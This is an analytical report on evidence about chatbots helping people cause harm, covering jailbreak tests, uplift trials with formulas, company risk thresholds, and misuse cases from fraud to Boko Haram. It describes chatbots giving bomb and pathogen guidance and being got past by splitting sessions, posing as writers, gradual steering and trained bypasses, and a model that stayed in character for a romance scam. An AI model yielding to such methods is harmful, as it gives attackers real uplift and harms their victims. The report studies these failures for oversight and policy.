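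The models refused around 80% of the questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Questions about knives and guns are hard to restrict because so many lawful ones resemble the dangerous ones. That is less of an excuse for answering questions about chemical weapons, which classifiers like Anthropic's already cover, though many of the 27 models tested presumably had no such classifiers.

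The investigators in Washington and the journalists in London got past chatbots' safeguards on explosives, a topic the models in this study usually refused to discuss. A refusal rate of 80% for mostly ordinary wording is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond to someone who has looked up a bypass.

### Testers who posed as teenagers

Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and mostly asked their questions directly, without trying to bypass safeguards. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that they ran hundreds of tests between November 5 and December 11, 2025. They used the default free versions of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

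In tests described in Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, researchers posed as teenagers who signaled an interest in violence. They based the scenarios on real kinds of attack in the United States and the European Union, such as school shootings and knife attacks. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!': Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, with advice on targets or weapons. The title quotes DeepSeek's parting words to a user who had been asking about rifles.

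Hardly any of this was jailbreaking by the usual definition. Much of the information was probably ordinary, and a chatbot should normally be able to give the address of a public building or compare two hunting rifles. But the chatbots should have answered differently here because the user had given signs in the conversation of planning to hurt people. Fu and colleagues measured a similar failure when models had to infer a harmful aim.

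The remedy also differs, because making a model more resistant to clever prompts would do little when a teenager uses none. The developer has to train the model to detect warning signs and adjust its answers to otherwise ordinary questions, which risks more false alarms about people such as hunters and crime novelists. Two of the ten chatbots did not cross the halfway mark on the same test, so a mainstream chatbot can evidently do better than most of these did. A full assessment would also have to measure how often those two turned away harmless teenagers.

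### How far the results agree

| Tester | When | Models | Requests | Bypass | Who checked the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Spring 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Plans for a bombing or a grid attack | Common techniques, not disclosed | Investigators and outside experts | A plan from all four, each in under 12 hours |
| BBC | April 2026, repeated four months later | Several, including versions of Grok and Gemini | Bomb-making instructions | Publicly available techniques | Licensed specialists, who built a device | The device worked; most models refused on the repeat |
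| FAR.AI | October 2026 | Many, including versions of Grok and Gemini | Bomb-making instructions | Similar public techniques | FAR.AI's researchers | Detailed information from many models |
| Cisco | Reported in 2026 | 15 from five companies | Information on biological weapons | Gradual steering | Cisco's researchers | 8% to 88% success, depending on the model |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Published July 2026 | 27 | Over 2,300 requests based on terrorist use | None, or a claimed research purpose | Tech Against Terrorism's researchers | 32% usable; 42% with the research claim |
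| CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate | November to December 2025 | 10 chatbots, free versions | Help for a supposed teenager planning violence | Mostly none | The testers | Eight of ten assisted in over half of responses |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other. Cisco's 88% and Tech Against Terrorism's 32% could both be true of the same model.

An audit agency, a broadcaster and a security company separately found, on different subjects, that in 2026 outsiders with ordinary access could get past the safeguards of leading chatbots using techniques already in circulation. The BBC's specialists confirmed that at least one of the answers worked. The evidence is strongest for Gemini and Grok, since the British testers obtained bomb-making instructions from named versions of both. For ChatGPT and Claude, the evidence is mainly one government attempt each and Cisco's results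 on biology.

These tests do not show that anyone could have done the same. The techniques were public, but the people using them were professional investigators, journalists with time to spare, and security researchers. Choosing a technique that suits the model and noticing when an answer is wrong also take skill. Only the test with the supposed teenagers came close to measuring what an unskilled person gets by asking, and it mostly involved less specialized help.

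These failures are also compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that safeguards against biological misuse have become much harder to break, since bombing a building is probably one of the less protected subjects. Cisco's biology results are harder to explain this way, but the low end of its range, 8% in a short conversation, suggests that at least one developer's efforts had some effect.

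Many of the tested models are out of date. Google has withdrawn the version of Gemini that the BBC tested in April. The free chatbots that CNN and its partner used in late 2025 are a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new flagship models since GAO ran its tests in the spring. GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18, half a year after the tests. Because GAO withheld information about the models, outsiders can't check which of the tested versions are still in use.

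A replacement model may be safer, but it may also have the old model's weakness, as FAR.AI's success in October suggests. DeepSeek can't fully withdraw its main models because it has published their weights.

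## Whether the answers help anyone do harm

The companies' objection that GAO's test had no control group was about uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the chatbot than with other available sources, such as search engines, books and knowledgeable colleagues.

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio:

U = P₁ / P₀

Uplift is the ratio P₁/P₀, where P₁ is the person's chance of succeeding with the chatbot and P₀ is the chance without it. The ratio depends on the person as much as on the chatbot. A virologist who would succeed 80% of the time anyway can't get an uplift above 1.25, while a beginner with a 1% chance has far more room to improve. The ratio also doesn't show how many percentage points the chance rises. Going from 1% to 4% and going from 20% to 80% are both a fourfold uplift, but a person with a 4% chance still nearly always fails.

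### From an answer to an attack

Suppose an attack requires correct instructions, materials, the practical skill to use them, and no detection along the way. The chance of completing it is:

P = i × m × s × d

Here i is the chance of getting correct instructions, m of getting the materials, s of having the skill, and d of escaping detection, each given success at the steps before it. A user who bypasses the safeguards with probability b, and then gets a correct answer with probability c, has instructions from the chatbot with probability bc. If that fails, the user can still try ordinary sources, which work with probability i₀. So:

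i = bc + (1 − bc)i₀

The numbers in this example are invented. If ordinary sources give a beginner correct instructions 20% of the time, a bypass works 50% of the time, and 80% of the resulting answers are correct, then i is 52%.

| Invented situation | Instructions | Materials | Skill | No detection | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sources only | 20% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
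| Chatbot with safeguards | 52% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 1 in 770 |
| Perfect chatbot, no safeguards | 100% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 1 in 400 |
| Chatbot with safeguards that also coaches lab work | 52% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 190 |
| The same coaching, with stricter suppliers | 52% | 1% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 1,900 |

The chatbot with safeguards makes an attack by a beginner 2.6 times as likely. Better answers alone could at most double that, because a beginner with perfect instructions would still be bad at laboratory work and unable to get the materials. For a trained biologist who would find correct instructions 90% of the time without help, a perfect chatbot raises the chance of an attack by only about a tenth. Better safeguards matter most when instructions are the obstacle. If the chance of a bypass fell from 50% to 5%, the beginner's chance of getting correct instructions would be about 23%, hardly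 better than without a chatbot.

A chatbot that improves practical skill is more dangerous. In the example, its coaching makes an attack about ten times as likely as without a chatbot, but stricter suppliers cancel nearly all of that increase.

Real steps are harder to separate because one model may help with several. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, which makes materials harder to get. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can evade that screening. A version of OpenAI's model with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with the safeguards meant for release refused every request. A jailbreak could therefore raise the chance of getting materials as well as instructions.

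### Tests on paper

The best-known early trials tested planning and research, not laboratory work. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation reported on teams that role-played planning biological attacks, some with a chatbot and others with only the internet. Experts graded how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI published a trial the same month with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Participants with GPT-4 and the internet gave slightly more accurate answers than those with the internet alone, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete.

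The results looked different by 2025, when Anthropic ran longer trials in which novices worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then with the Claude 4 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, which made estimates of the effect imprecise.

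The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, measures the model alone. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to pick all the true statements and no others. With four statements, a random guess is right about one time in sixteen. Experts answered questions chosen to suit their specialties and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could look things up but couldn't consult a colleague or a language model. They averaged about 22%, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people behind a later laboratory trial. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, scored about 61%.

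That test's questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse. Comparisons with experts also depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes another set of questions in which models had to find and fix errors in published laboratory procedures. The median expert scored 42%, and every model tested scored lower.

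### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner do laboratory work. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Their tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

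Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

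Nine completions in total are far too few to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial tested only some of the steps between getting an answer and carrying out an attack. The models ran without safety classifiers, the laboratory supplied the materials, and participants did not have to avoid detection. The result is therefore evidence about whether beginners can get correct answers and use them, but it provides almost no evidence about the other steps.

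Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* suggests how much those other steps might matter. Forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. One simple way to get that answer is to suppose a fraction f of the risk comes from people limited by laboratory skill, and only this fraction grows fivefold. The total risk is then 1 + 4f times what it was, which is 2 if f is a quarter. The forecasters may well have reasoned differently, but a large gain in one skill need not produce an equal gain in danger.

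### Novices at a keyboard

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

The sample is weaker than it looks because most of the eight sets depend on the same ten people. These ten, who came from non-science backgrounds, did the written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between working with AI and without it, which is a sensible way to control for ability. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each.

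In 2025, safeguards were apparently not much of an obstacle to participants seeking dual-use information. About 90% reported little difficulty getting it, although the developers probably meant to allow some of it.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The plausible range for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the range for written tasks starts at 2.63. The two studies measured different things, so it is a coincidence that the ranges nearly meet, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in results.

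This is partly because experts write the test questions. They use the right technical terms and include the details that matter, while a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention. A beginner is also worse at spotting a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for one of the tasks. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

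People also got less out of the models than the models could provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices using them, so some novices must have ignored or spoiled good answers. In the laboratory, the participants who used the models most were no more likely than other participants to succeed at growing cells.

Some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

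Biologists call this hands-on ability tacit knowledge, and they disagree about how much protection it offers. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. The laboratory trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But almost no one completed the full sequence, and making an explosive is a different problem from making a virus. Tacit knowledge seems to be a real barrier, though a lower one for some tasks than specialists assumed.

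Both trials are also out of date, since neither included a model released after August 2025. The leading score on the Virology Capabilities Test has since risen from about 42% to about 61%. Errors with DNA sequences were one of the main failures in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer of them and warn against treating the trial's result as a worst case.

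Automation could weaken the skill barrier too. In 2025 a version of GPT-5 without refusals scored 0.15 on a test of programming a laboratory robot, compared with 0.22 for people. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a newer test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out on its own. If machines take over the delicate work, the finding about undergraduates' poor laboratory skills will matter less.

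### The transcripts in The New York Times

In April 2026, Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* brought the dispute to a wider public. It drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with The New York Times, which withheld the dangerous details. The Malaysian newspaper The Star later carried the full article as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

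One of the scientists was David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in summer 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, then described how to release it in a public transit system to cause many casualties with little chance of arrest. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. It chilled him that the chatbot was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

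Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested public chatbots, sometimes posing as a crime writer or an ethicist and often as a version of himself. ChatGPT discussed how to spread biological material over a city, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude wrote a recipe for a toxin to sterilize rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt it to people. In 2023 he had asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen capable of mass killing. He put the unassembled components in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House.

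That demonstration covers more of the steps toward harm than a transcript does, because Esvelt obtained the materials as well as the instructions. But he is an expert who could recognize a correct answer, so it can't show what a beginner would have managed. It also can't show uplift, since a geneticist might have compiled the same list without a chatbot.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. OpenAI took a similar view of the conversation about spreading material over a city. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's Gemini conversations harmless and the information in them publicly available. It also said its newest models would refuse the more serious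 requests in the article. One of these came from another scientist, who had received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. That scientist thought the instructions were partly wrong but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

Sanderford's distinction is sound for novices, since the participants in the laboratory trial had plenty of fluent instructions and still mostly failed. It is less reassuring about people who already have the skill. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts, including Jens Kuhn, who once worked at one of the most secure laboratories in the United States. He said that experienced attackers often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it, and that logistical advice could help them refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur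 could build a virus, a task he compared to reassembling a Swiss watch, but he too worried about experienced people using AI.

Neither the laboratory trial nor the written one measured that kind of help, because both recruited novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can carry out some design work themselves and let an expert test many more designs than before. Fully assessing uplift would require trials with trained biologists, but these would be uncomfortable to run, and a company might be reluctant to publish the results.

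Outsiders can't settle whether the transcripts are dangerous, because the newspaper left out the details needed to judge. But the article shows that specialists who read the conversations disagreed with the companies about some of them.

### Information that is already public

The companies' most common defense is that a chatbot only repeats information anyone can find. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, largely agrees and thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now.

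But public information can be hard to use. Someone using a search engine has to know what to look for, decide which sources to trust and fit the pieces together. A chatbot does much of this in one conversation and, as Relman found, can raise considerations the user never thought of. GAO's estimate of the time its investigators saved depends on the same argument, but nobody tested it.

The controlled trials are a better guide because their comparison groups had access to the same public information. Any difference between the groups comes from having a model gather and explain that information, and sometimes correct or garble it. The benefit was large on written problems in 2025. It seems to have been modest in the laboratory, though the six days saved in growing cells would matter to somebody who feared discovery. The public availability of information is therefore a reason to measure uplift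 against the internet, but it doesn't by itself show that the uplift is zero.

The defense also weakens the companies' case for safeguards. If public sources were as good as the chatbot, blocking its answers would do little to stop an attacker, and there would be little reason to inconvenience honest biologists.

### From evidence to a threshold

Companies can't wait for certainty before they release a model, so some set capability thresholds in advance. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, and a model that might have it must have stronger safeguards. According to BGR, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats.

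To find out what a model can do, testers use a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses, so that they measure its ability separately from its safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with questions about every stage of making and releasing a biological weapon, with troubleshooting tests, and with comparisons to human experts. SecureBio ran its own tests.

None of these gives a number at which help becomes "meaningful". Hong and colleagues see no consensus on how much uplift for novices would count. A company could conclude from their trial that mid-2025 models did not provide meaningful help, or from Zhang and colleagues' study that models of the same period did.

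In June 2025, OpenAI still placed o3 below the High threshold. In July it introduced ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was OpenAI's first product classified as High in biology. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in August, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio had found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, so a difference in measured ability can't explain why OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High but not o3. OpenAI appears to have become less willing to assume that models near the threshold were safe.

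eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* describes some of OpenAI's safeguards. Besides suspending accounts, the company involves the police where appropriate and protects its own computers, since a thief who took the model's weights would escape the other safeguards. With the safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biological tests.

The safeguards that a threshold requires still have to be tested. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biological classifiers turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests in the test of evading DNA screening. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. If the early version had been released, the classifiers would still have been in place, but an attacker who got past them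 would have faced a model that was much less likely to refuse.

### Whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in fall 2025, after the model's release, even though employees kept finding troubling answers. The article adds that executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Pearl's account of the same *Journal* report doesn't mention a downgrade.

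OpenAI's published documents suggest otherwise. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 12, 2025) says OpenAI was "continuing to treat" the new model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5 at launch, and was keeping the corresponding safeguards. It doesn't mention any reduction for GPT-5. In August 2026, OpenAI also treated the GPT-5.6 models then entering ChatGPT as High in both areas.

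The documents don't quite rule out a downgrade. The November addendum concerns GPT-5's successor, and the words "at launch" leave open whether GPT-5 was downgraded later. OpenAI could also have changed an internal assessment while keeping its public, precautionary one.

The name "GPT-5" may also cause confusion because it covered a family of models. In the August 2025 card, OpenAI gave the High rating to the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, but not to the fast model that answered most questions. In May 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first of its fast "Instant" models to be treated as High. This is hard to reconcile with the November addendum unless "GPT-5.1" there meant only the Thinking version. A user in late 2025 could therefore have been using a GPT-5 model without a High rating even if OpenAI had never downgraded one.

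## What criminals, extremists and state-linked scientists have done

Evidence about criminals, extremists and state-linked scientists comes from company logs, police files and interviews with former fighters. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory trial, these people may want to hurt others and hide what they are doing. None of this evidence includes a control group, so it can show that someone used a chatbot for a harmful purpose, but seldom how much the chatbot helped.

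### Theft and fraud

The best-documented harm comes from computer crime. In its September 2026 report on banned accounts, Anthropic describes several thieves it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others broke into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. After one break-in, an attacker spent about three weeks using the victim's stolen AI credentials to attack other organizations. The studio that ran fake dating profiles on Claude reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

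These crimes have real victims, but it is hard to know how many were harmed only because the criminals used Claude. Thieves stole and resold data in much the same way before they had chatbots. Anthropic judges AI's contribution by an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no record of the same people working without a model for comparison.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's five biology cases are harder to interpret, because the company reports no injuries and it isn't certain that anyone meant harm. All five involve working scientists who got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. The company withheld their names, institutions and locations. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

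| Research | What the scientists used Claude for | What the safeguards did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Applying for a grant, later editing research material | Blocked the application but allowed later editing | Anthropic banned the accounts; the research continued |
| Avian influenza in mammals | Planning studies, analyzing data, editing | Kept the work off the stronger models | Apparently still at an early stage |
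| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Writing a whole grant application | Allowed it | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Building a catalog and software to design new molecules | Mostly allowed it | Anthropic banned the account |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Redesigning them on a computer, writing progress reports | Mostly allowed it | Anthropic banned both accounts |

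The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they intended to work at a military institute.

The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Claude still helped the people behind it. Claude later edited research material that described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function. It also wrote much of the code that let the researchers' platform send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The developer had described that feature as a remedy for over-refusal, which honest biologists also often complain about.

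The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the labels on the data suggested that the laboratory had physical samples of the virus. In this case, the classifiers left the researcher with two weak models and mainly clerical help.

The other three are hard to call jailbreaks, because Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to keep beginners away from known weapons that could kill on a large scale, not to stop this kind of work. The orthopoxvirus application was about weakening a virus, and the venom and toxin projects had largely medical aims. But all three could also produce knowledge useful to a weapons program. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in official progress reports.

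### Why Anthropic could not tell what the research was for

The requests alone did not reveal the purpose of the research, because so much biology is dual-use. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, since a skilled user would present the work as ordinary science. Some scientists may not know the purpose themselves, as happened in the Soviet program.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but that such work at a military institution is concerning (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, but Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples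 of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, objected that the work was not suspicious in itself, as the physician and journalist Céline Gounder reported in September 2026. If he is right, the case for suspicion depends on the circumstances, such as the military institute and the hidden accounts. How much each of these should count is a matter of probability:

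O₁ = O₀ × P(clue | weapons work) / P(clue | legitimate work)

Here O₀ is the odds that a project is weapons work before anyone considers the clue, and O₁ is the odds afterward. The fraction compares how often the clue appears in each kind of project. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 99, and military institutes are five times as common in weapons work as in legitimate research. The odds rise to 5 to 99, which is still a probability of only about 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

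Anthropic doesn't serve the countries in question, so anyone there who uses Claude has to get around the restriction, whether to design a weapon or to check the statistics in a malaria paper. A disguised location is therefore almost no evidence that a user in those countries is working on a weapon. Deliberately vague progress reports are more suggestive, though a scientist might also be vague to protect an unpublished result.

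Anthropic could ban the users without settling the question because they had broken its regional rules whatever their purpose, so the bans are not findings that anyone was building a weapon. When the company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the five cases are evidence that state-linked researchers want its models and know how to evade its controls, but do not show that a biological threat is imminent. That narrower conclusion is well supported. Koblentz's objection is a bigger problem for Weber's description of the scientists than for Anthropic's conclusion.

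### A rocket test in Yemen

The purpose was much clearer in one of the report's conventional weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes that the context points to the Houthi militia.

The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through, partly because the group hid the software's purpose and divided the work among sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, since within hours the engineers were asking Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the ban didn't affect the simulation tools the engineers had already built, which run without Claude.

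### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

On July 25, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT for help with poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. The chatbot gave some of them detailed instructions. Specialists in biology and counterterrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow the instructions.

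OpenAI banned the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities, and no federal law required it to. CybersecAsia and The Decoder both summarized the investigation, and neither mentions an attack by any of the users.

It is unclear how many of these people wanted to hurt someone and how many were testing the chatbot. Kevin Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer in his conversations, which might have looked much the same as theirs to a reviewer. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred people are roughly one user in a million, and a group that small could easily be mostly curious people. It could also include a few who intended harm, and a ban alone leaves them free to continue elsewhere.

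It is also unclear from the summaries how many of the users needed a jailbreak. The safeguards failed more badly if someone got workable instructions by asking plainly than if someone spent a week finding a way around them.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from a July 2026 study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria, by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Juelich had worked on the subject for almost a decade and said that getting people to talk took a lot of trust, according to *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a page from Maryland's counterterrorism information center (MCAC).

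Former members said both of the movement's factions used AI before, during and after attacks, and named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists the uses they described, including identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons, designing explosives and reviewing failed operations. Foreign trainers linked to Islamic State taught selected commanders how to write prompts and get past refusals. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session.

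Each faction also set up a specialist unit to run its accounts and subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they sent their questions to the unit or a commander, who passed back the answers. A faction with such a unit doesn't lose its skill in using chatbots when one knowledgeable person dies or defects.

The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members described the refusals as manageable because trained users could try a bypass, ask the foreign trainers for help or switch to another account. Some requests were harmless enough that a chatbot would probably have answered anyone, but others, about explosives and attack planning, were exactly what the safeguards are meant to stop.

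Several former members said the help had real effects. One credited AI with more powerful bombs, and another said it had taught the group to send 20 fighters where it might once have sent 200. A third told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

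Interviews like these can provide information missing from a company's logs, such as who trained the users and what they did with the answers. But the 57 interviews rely on the memories of only 27 people, some of whom may have heard the same stories in the same camps. Former fighters may also exaggerate what they knew, or credit a chatbot with an improvement that came from a foreign trainer. Because of the rule that kept ordinary fighters away from the chatbots, those who only received orders had to take someone else's word for where the advice came from.

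Juelich didn't try to measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She also didn't test whether the same methods work on current safeguards. The Washington Examiner dates her interviews to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. The training sessions took place between 2023 and 2025, so much of the testimony must concern models that companies have since replaced.

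Even with these limits, the whole study would be hard to dismiss, because members of rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave broadly similar accounts of training, specialist units and ways around refusals. The study is good evidence that an organized group got past the safeguards of the time, but weaker evidence about how many more people died as a result.

Some former members said that the group had considered weapons of mass casualty, but its use of AI remained conventional.

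### Attacks by individuals

Police and prosecutors have documented chatbot use in several attacks by lone offenders. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program to look up explosives.

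The same month, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates at school. He had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, DW reports. A manifesto can draw attention to an attack, but ChatGPT could help write one without giving him any dangerous knowledge.

Chat records are useful to the police mainly as evidence of what a suspect intended, and less useful for measuring uplift. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers both carried out their attacks, so whatever safeguards they encountered didn't stop them, but this doesn't show that the bombers needed a chatbot.

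Some lists of attacks involving AI also include uses other than getting instructions from a chatbot. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremist groups, includes the driver who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. According to United with Israel, he had used AI-enabled smart glasses in his preparations.

The researchers Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. The rise may well be real, but the count could have risen even if chatbots were no more useful to attackers than before, because ChatGPT was gaining ordinary users and investigators had more reason to check suspects' chat histories.

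### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reported that she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead at the school, apparently from a self-inflicted gunshot wound.

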